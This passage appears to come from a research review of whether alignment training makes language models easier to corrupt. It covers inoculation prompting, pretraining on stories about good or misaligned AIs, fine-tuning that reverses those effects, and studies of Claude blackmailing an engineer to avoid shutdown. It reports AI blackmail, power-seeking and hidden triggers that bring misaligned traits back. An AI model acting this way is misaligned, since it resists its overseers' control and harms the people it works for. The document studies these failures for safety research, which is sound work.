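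### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed data without the model learning to show the flaw in normal use. The developer adds an instruction asking for the flaw to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. In one test, *Inoculation Prompting* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered questions in English but still often used capitals.

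The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. The researchers trained models on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Even the harmless tastes caused some misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaw had no such benefit. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found reductions of 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning at production scale, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

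The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising. In ordinary training, the push on the score of the correct next token is proportional to

1 − p

where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives a malicious token a probability of 5%, the push is 0.95. If an instruction to be malicious raises the probability to 80%, the push is only 0.20, so the training has less reason to change the model's general character. A different paper with the same main title, the *Inoculation Prompting* of Wichers and colleagues, supports this account. Instructions that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training work better as inoculations.

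Inoculation makes the behaviour rarer in ordinary use but does not remove it. After inoculated training on insecure code, the instruction "You write insecure code" still made the model broadly misaligned, although the researchers had not used that instruction in training and it doesn't ask for malice. Riché and colleagues found that several kinds of prompt could bring an inoculated trait back. Some shared keywords with the inoculation prompt or copied its structure, and others negated it. The effect of negated prompts is plausible because a model retains much of X when it represents "not X". The training has tied the trait to certain words, and a negated prompt still contains them.

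These models behave well by default but turn bad at an unexpected phrase, as the Waluigi conjecture would predict. However, they were not trained against the bad behaviour, because their training data contained it and the instruction only limited when they show it. The hidden triggers are left over from that training, so they provide little evidence about models whose training data contained only good behaviour.

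The triggers also depend on the method. Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait, which they attached during training and then removed. The simplest version left fewer and much weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. It also worked on traits that no prompt could bring out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it. Across nine test cases, it strongly suppressed unwanted traits, but the uncertainty was too large to say how much better it is overall.

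### Documents about good and bad AIs

Another way to vary a model's training is to change how the training text portrays AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic articles, stories and lectures about AIs that seize power or deceive people. For others, they added documents about AIs that face the same temptations and behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

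The researchers tested the models on questions with two possible actions. One question asks an AI designing its successor whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that the synthetic documents covered, when the prompt told the model it was an AI. In post-training, a later stage that was the same for every model, the models learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

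| What the model read about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Almost nothing | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout training | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned AIs, only in the last 9% or so | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned AIs, only in the last 1% or less | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Well-behaved AIs, throughout training | 9.2% | 12.4% |
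| Well-behaved AIs, only in the last 9% or so | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Well-behaved AIs, only in the last 1% or less | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Models that had read about well-behaved AIs made far fewer misaligned choices, and this improvement largely survived post-training. It also extended to 1,503 questions from a textbook that no synthetic document covered, where the rate measured before post-training was 6% instead of 40%. The models got somewhat worse during post-training, which Tice and colleagues attribute to its safety examples, since these dealt with misuse by people and not with AIs seeking power. The rates stayed far below 41%, so post-training weakened the improvement but did not reverse it.

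The model that read about misaligned AIs throughout started out worse than the model that read ordinary text, but ended up much better after the same post-training. Learning more about bad behaviour seems to have made good behaviour easier to train, which is the Waluigi conjecture in reverse. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen a lot of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, so later training can target it more easily.

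This result is weak evidence. The two models trained on the same kind of documents late in training ended up worse than the ordinary model. The odd model's misalignment also dropped sharply early in midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training, while it was still being trained on documents about misaligned AIs, and the researchers have no explanation for the drop. They trained only one model of each kind, so the results could be due to chance.

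A less prominent experiment in the same paper is more relevant to the claim. The researchers took their four main models after post-training and fine-tuned each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned on all three datasets. The rates of misalignment varied, but no kind of pretraining led to consistently lower rates. The model trained throughout on text about well-behaved AIs had been by far the best behaved before this fine-tuning, but it was neither reliably harder nor easier to make misaligned.

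This comes close to the required experiment, because the models differed only in the documents about AI they were trained on. It has the same weakness as the GPT-4o comparison, since each model got a single fixed amount of bad advice. It also varied the documents and not the post-training, so it can't show whether refusal training makes reversal easier.

### Do the effects survive later training?

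Evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether good behaviour simply wears off with further training. Tice and colleagues continued training their models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and every model kept roughly the level of misalignment it had after post-training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that link being a good assistant with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, though that model had seen far fewer relevant tokens. This advantage disappeared after both models were trained on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions.

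These results don't necessarily conflict, because Tice and colleagues used billions of tokens of synthetic documents and Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about five million. But more data doesn't always help. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used up to a billion tokens on models of up to 110 billion parameters and found that a small amount of later training could undo the effect.

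They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. It can follow a charter with rules about fairness, or it can pick the cheapest crew. One version of a model read 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, and another read about AIs that maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit lead to the same choice. When the researchers tested them on cases where the two conflict, the models mostly did what they had read about. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other motive:

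| What the model read about | Follows that motive, no conflicting examples | Follows that motive, 2% conflicting examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The 164 examples that outweighed 190 million tokens were the only ones in the final stage of training that favoured one motive over the other. The other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. In a real training run, good examples would normally compete with the bad ones.

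The reversal from charter to profit was more complete than the reversal from profit to charter. This could be because picking the cheapest crew is simple and familiar from ordinary text, while the charter is a list of invented rules. If so, how easily a behaviour can be reversed depends a lot on how natural the new behaviour is, whatever the model was trained to do before.

Reversing the charter model's behaviour with only 164 examples doesn't show that reading about the charter made the model more likely to chase profit. That would require the charter model to choose profit more often than a model that had read neither set of documents, after both were trained on the same 164 examples. Across three models, Baines and colleagues found that the mix of final examples mattered much more than how much the model had read, or about which motive. This suggests that the earlier training became largely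 irrelevant, and gives no sign that it backfired.

The model that switched to profit could still recite the charter and still said in conversation that it preferred following rules, but its decisions no longer reflected either. The charter also had less influence when the researchers replaced the example decisions with reinforcement learning. Reading about the charter had raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

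Training on some of the rules also did little to make models follow the rest. When the final examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, models learned those five perfectly. But the largest model followed the other two only 53% of the time, compared with 19% if it had never read the charter. In a second setting, a fictional version of the Python programming language, models followed the rules missing from the examples less and less as training went on. Fine-tuning on part of a set of behaviours can therefore weaken the rest, but the models neglected the other rules rather than doing the opposite.

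### Training against blackmail

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several of Anthropic's attempts to stop this through training, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.

Training directly against the behaviour, with about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset with a tenth of the tokens, in which the AI advises a person facing a temptation rather than facing one itself, worked just as well. Claude rewrote each answer in this dataset to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was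 19%.

Direct training matters most for the claim because it targets only one behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that it reduced misbehaviour on the dilemmas but not on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. The training therefore failed to generalise. If suppressing blackmail had strengthened a hidden opposite, the audit results should have got worse, but the researchers report only that they didn't improve.

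Claude also behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that safety training attached good behaviour to the character Claude, and that under another name the model falls back on what it learned about AIs from science fiction and other pretraining text. A very small change to the prompt was therefore enough to worsen its behaviour, but it is unclear whether safety training left the other characters as they were or made them worse. Giving the same dilemmas to the model as it was before safety training would settle this. If the renamed AI misbehaved more after safety training than before, that would be the first clear support for the conjecture that training against a behaviour makes reversal easier.

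Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, to change what the models expected of AIs in general. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the model kept improving. This was an easier test than the one Baines and colleagues ran, because the later training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

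### Which way the evidence leans

None of the studies covered here shows that training a model to behave well makes it easier to corrupt. Those that varied safety training, or something similar, before trying to corrupt the models found either no consistent difference or some protection. The earlier results on toxic neurons and unlearning also suggested protection.

Nearly all these tests used fine-tuning, but the conjecture was originally about prompts. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new character, while a prompt can only bring out one that the model already has. If safety training does sharpen a hidden opposite character, prompting should reveal it. Wang and colleagues address this only in passing, remarking that their helpful-only o3-mini still refused some kinds of request and was often easier to jailbreak on those than the safety-trained version. This again suggests that safety training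 makes reversal harder, but it concerns requests for forbidden help, and a model that gives such help has not necessarily become malicious.

Protection against one method does not imply protection against another. Safety training could make a model harder to corrupt with rewards, make no difference to fine-tuning on bad advice, and make some short phrase more effective at eliciting the unwanted behaviour. A fair test would include prompts written separately for each version of the model, since a jailbreak that relies on the assistant character may have no effect on a base model.

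The fine-tuning half of the experiment would take fairly little compute, because Tice and colleagues have released their models, which differ only in their training text about AI. Fine-tuning each model on 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples of bad advice, with several runs at each size, would show which model's behaviour reverses with the fewest examples.
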